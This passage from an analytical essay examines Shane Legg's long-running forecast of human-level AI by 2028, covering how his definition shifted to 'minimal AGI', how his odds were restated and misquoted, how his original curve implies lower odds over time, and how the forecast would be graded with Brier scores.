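This criticism has some merit. In 2011 many people took human-level AI to include scientific creativity, as the Oxford conference form did. Anyone who understood Legg that way would now see him place the same achievement three to six years after minimal AGI, or about 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. The label "minimal" also became prominent when the date was close, and Legg works for a company with an interest in how people define AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes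 a related criticism of the Levels of AGI. Having several levels makes it harder to move a single goalpost, but there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or the benchmarks, and both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scheme.

One reply is that Legg only renamed what he had always meant. This is clearly correct for the period since 2023, because he describes minimal AGI in nearly the same words he used to describe AGI to Patel. Morris and colleagues trace the definition further back, to Legg's 2008 thesis and his early use of the term, but Legg co-authored their paper, so it is not independent evidence.

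The 2011 interview is better evidence. Legg told Kruel that once a human-level AGI existed, the people who understood it would be more likely than the machine to scale it up to something significantly superhuman. This would be odd if he meant a machine as good as the best AI researchers, but it makes sense for one with more ordinary abilities. In December 2011 he also predicted a "proto-AGI" with basic skills that could solve simple problems, so human-level AGI had to mean something more capable than that. Together, these statements favour the modest reading but don't rule out the harder one.

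The history of the term "AGI" does little to clarify what Legg meant by "human-level". He suggested the term to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title. The book's definition, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, mentions self-understanding and learning to solve new problems but doesn't compare AGI with people. Legg told Fry that he had thought of AGI as a field of study. Others then began asking when AGI would arrive, so the term came to mean a kind of machine and needed a definition. He conceded that perhaps he should have supplied one.

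Minimal AGI requires less brilliance than the Oxford definition but is stricter about failures. The Oxford definition required a machine to replace people in "virtually all" cognitive tasks, which leaves room for a few failures, while a machine passes Legg's test only if a determined team can find none.

Legg anticipated some of this argument in 2009, when he predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived even after it had. But sceptics are about equally likely to deny it whether or not AGI has arrived, so their denials don't help settle the question. In September 2026, Legg also said that AGI had not arrived.

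## How the forecast has been repeated, misquoted, revised and scored

Legg restated his forecast in public at least five times between February 2022 and September 2026, each time giving even odds of human-level AI by about 2028. In November 2026 he raised the odds to 65%.

Legg restated the forecast most loosely in 2022, on DeepMind's own podcast, in remarks excerpted in *DeepMind*. He told the host, Hannah Fry, that he had always felt the chance of AGI was about 50-50 "somewhere around 2030-ish", and that this still seemed reasonable. If it did not come within a decade, he guessed it might take "three decades or so". That would be around 2052, close to the 90% date of 2050 that he gave Kruel. It is hard to reconcile with the curve on his blog, which gives almost no chance of such a long wait.

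In 2023 Legg again gave 2028 as his estimate, telling TIME that he had yet to change his mind. That October, Patel read him the December 2011 blog post and asked how he had made such a good estimate so early. Legg explained his reasoning and said he thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, but that he would not be surprised by a miss because research often runs into unexpected problems. When Patel asked what would most likely cause a delay, Legg said he didn't know, and that all the remaining problems looked solvable with a number of years of research.

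When Fry interviewed Legg again in December 2025, he gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

He kept to the same figure in a September 2026 Financial Times interview, which 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) summarised in Chinese. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed. Legg disagreed. He thought Astra did not meet even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work.

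Ten weeks later, on 25 November 2026, Legg wrote on X that minimal AGI was more than 50% likely before 2028, and then put the figure at 65%. "Before 2028" is clearer than "by 2028" because it sets the deadline at the end of 2027, thirteen months after he wrote. If his earlier statements allowed for arrival during 2028, he was both raising the probability and shortening the deadline.

### Misquotations

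Boys Who Cried AI, an unsigned website that tracks AGI predictions, gives 2018 as the year Legg predicted and marks the prediction closed and incorrect. Its entry, *Shane Legg*, cites the LessWrong interview and quotes Legg as saying that his modal estimate was around 2025, with a distribution that "puts significant mass on the years around 2018".

That sentence is not in the interview, where Legg answered the question about timing with only three years, 2018, 2028 and 2050. The mode of 2025 does come from his blog, and 2018 was the early end of the 90% range he published there in 2009, so the writer may have assembled the quotation from other statements. Even if the quotation were genuine, it would not support the verdict, because it gives 2025 as the most likely year. The entry also says that 2018 passed without human-level AI on Legg's "own criteria", but he gave Kruel no criteria.

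Some news coverage of the Patel interview made a milder error, crediting "50% by 2028" to the blog post of December 2011. The post gave a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. The 50% figure comes from Kruel's interview, six months earlier. The confusion probably arose because Patel read out the mean and the mode correctly and Legg replied with a 50% chance. The numerical difference is small, since the blog's curve gives about a 57% chance of arrival before 2028.

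Frontier Voices' *shane legg*, an AI-generated profile, attributes to Legg a 2009 forecast of a 50-50 chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. His post that year contained neither the phrase nor the 50% figure. The profile draws on an archive of his statements that begins in 2017, so it cannot have taken the claim from the original post. The claim may come from the December 2025 podcast, where Legg traced the 2028 date to his 2009 blog.

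The most misleading version appears in Improve the News' *Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence, and When?*, which collects public figures' claims about AGI. It attributes to Legg a 50% chance of AGI within three years and then a "5-50% chance of extinction ONE YEAR LATER". The source is an X post from 22 January 2025, whose author Improve the News does not name. The line is almost certainly someone else's summary of the 2011 interview, since 5%, 50% and the one-year interval all appear there.

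Kruel asked Legg for the probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI". Legg replied that the answer depended a lot on definitions. He thought humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would probably play a part. But he thought extinction within a year of human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. On extinction within a year, he said, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added, "I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this."

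The 2025 line turns this admission of ignorance into a range and leaves out Kruel's condition. Multiplying the line's two parts gives a 2.5% to 25% chance of AGI by 2028 followed by extinction within a year. Legg's answer does not support that calculation, because his figures applied only to badly done AI and he did not say how likely AI was to be badly done.

The line also presents a 2011 guess as if it were current in 2025. In 2023 Legg told TIME there was a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would have worked out how to make powerful AI systems behave as their creators intend. But he also took the danger seriously in 2011, when he told Kruel that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind.

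### Whether the forecast ever changed

Legg's headline date has been remarkably steady, but his original forecast implied lower odds for 2028 with each year that passed without AGI.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let F(t) be the probability that the original forecast assigned to arrival by year t. If AGI has not arrived by then, the chance left for arrival by 2028 is

(0.5 − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

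The numerator is the probability Legg originally gave to human-level AI arriving between t and 2028. The denominator is the probability he gave to it not arriving by t. At his 2018 date, F(t) is 0.1, so the result is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44%.

Calculating percentages for later dates requires a full curve. The table uses both the log-normal curve that passes through the three dates Legg gave Kruel and the narrower curve from his blog, for which 0.57 replaces 0.5 in the formula. Each percentage is the forecast that someone who accepted the corresponding curve should have given at the time if they had since learned only that AGI had not arrived.

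| Date | What Legg said | Interview curve | Blog curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | About 50% by around 2030 | 41% | 62% |
| October 2023 | 50% by 2028 | 25% | 40% |
| December 2025 | 50% by 2028 (minimal AGI) | 13% | 24% |
| September 2026 | 50% by 2028 (minimal AGI) | 9% | 16% |
| November 2026 | 65% before 2028 (minimal AGI) | 7% | 14% |

In 2022 Legg's view was still roughly what his old forecasts implied. His "2030-ish" was two years later than 2028, but the year of even odds on the interview curve had by then moved to 2032. From 2023 on, his forecasts were well above both curves. Here "by 2028" means before the start of 2028. Including all of 2028, and shifting the other two dates the same way, raises the interview curve's last figure from 7% to about 14%, still far below anything Legg said.

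Legg told Patel in the present tense that he thought there was a 50% chance, which suggests he was not only reporting his old forecast. The claim that he never changed his forecast is therefore true only of the number he quoted, which stayed the same until November 2026. By keeping it at 50%, he was implying that AGI would come sooner than his original forecast had implied, unless he had changed what he was forecasting.

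A change of target could explain some of this. Suppose that in 2011 Legg meant what he now calls full AGI. In December 2025 his 50% date for that was about 2031 to 2034. By then the interview curve's 50% date had moved to 2035, so he would still have become slightly more optimistic. On the blog curve the date is 2030, and an easier target would account for the whole difference. Whether he has become more optimistic therefore depends on which of his two 2011 forecasts is treated as the original and on what he meant by human-level.

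The November figure of 65% needs more explanation. Moving from 7% to 65% requires evidence about 23 times more likely to appear if AGI is coming before 2028 than if it isn't, or about 11 times if the starting point is the blog curve's 14%. That is strong evidence, but AI improved enormously between 2011 and 2026, and few people in 2011 would have expected the systems of late 2026 to exist unless AGI was close. Legg also works at a company that builds such systems and presumably sees them before the public does. He is therefore better informed than most forecasters, but he also has at least as large a stake in AGI as he did in 2011.

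### How other forecasters moved

Legg told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, had both thought him "pretty crazy" for his prediction. In 2023 both changed their minds and predicted human-level AI within five to 20 years.

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. The 2016 survey put a 50% chance of this at 2061. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* put it at 2059. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the 2022 median as 2060 and the 2023 median as 2047. The researchers' forecast thus moved 13 years closer to Legg's 2028 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving by at most two years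 between 2016 and 2022.

The researchers' 50% year was still 19 years later than Legg's. Part of that gap comes from the question, since beating human workers at every task is far harder than matching what people can typically do. Wording also has a large effect. When the 2023 survey asked a similar-sounding question about the automation of all occupations, the 50% year was 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier. Researchers' forecasts therefore moved closer to Legg's under this wording too, but neither wording's date deserves much trust by itself.

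A December 2024 survey, reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, shows how far off such dates can be. Respondents estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. By October 2026, about 28 years earlier, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

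Benjamin Todd compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He found that AI researchers had expected slower progress than occurred, and that superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, had expected even slower progress. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

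This record makes Legg's early date look more reasonable than it did in 2011, and it gives him a good reason to have stayed above his old curves. It is weaker support for 2028 in particular, because most of the forecasts Todd checked concerned benchmarks and company revenue, and an AI can advance quickly on both while still failing at something most people find easy. He and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

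### Scoring

Legg told Patel that if human-level AI had not arrived by 2028, someone would say to him in 2029, "Shane, you were wrong", and he would have to remind them that he had only said 50%.

The Brier score is a standard way to grade a forecast like this. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2018, so Legg's 10% scores 0.1², or 0.01, which is very good. But anyone who thought human-level AI was far away scored at least as well, so the 2018 result is weak evidence of who understood the subject better.

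Legg's 50% forecast for 2028 will score 0.25 whether or not human-level AI arrives by then. The outcome can only affect how his score compares with other people's, so the table sets his forecast beside those of two of the groups that answered the same question or a close variant in 2011 and 2012. The figure for Kruel's interviewees is taken from a straight line between their median year for a 10% chance, 2025, and their median year for a 50% chance, 2035.

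| Forecast | Chance by 2028 | Score if AGI has come | Score if it has not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, interview, 2011 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Legg, blog, 2009–11 | 57% | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Kruel's interviewees, 2011–12 | 22% | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Legg on X, November 2026 | 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |

Legg will score much better than both groups if AGI arrives by 2028, and worse by a smaller margin if it doesn't. One result cannot show that 50% was the right probability. Testing that would require many 50% forecasts from the same person and a count of how many came true.

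Adding up the scores for Legg's three dates does not help much, because the total is the same whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2049. In either case he gets 0.01 for 2018, 0.25 for 2028 and 0.01 for 2050, a total of 0.27. He does badly, with a total of 1.07, only if AGI arrives after 2050 or never.

A finer method scores each forecast by the probability it gave to the year in which AGI actually arrives. If that year were 2027, Legg would score about the same as Kruel's interviewees, whose median date was seven years later than his. His interview curve puts about 3.6% on 2027, and the straight line for the interviewees puts 4% on it. Legg gave a much higher chance of arrival by 2028 because he also put a lot of probability on the years up to 2026, which have now nearly all passed.

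Legg's later statements are also forecasts, and they put more probability on the next year. Someone who had carried the interview curve forward without any other news would now give minimal AGI a 7% chance of arriving before 2028. That forecast would score 0.86 if it arrived by then and almost zero if it did not (lower is better). Legg's 65% forecast would score 0.12 if minimal AGI arrived and 0.42 if it did not. In the second case, he would have scored better by leaving his forecast at 50%.
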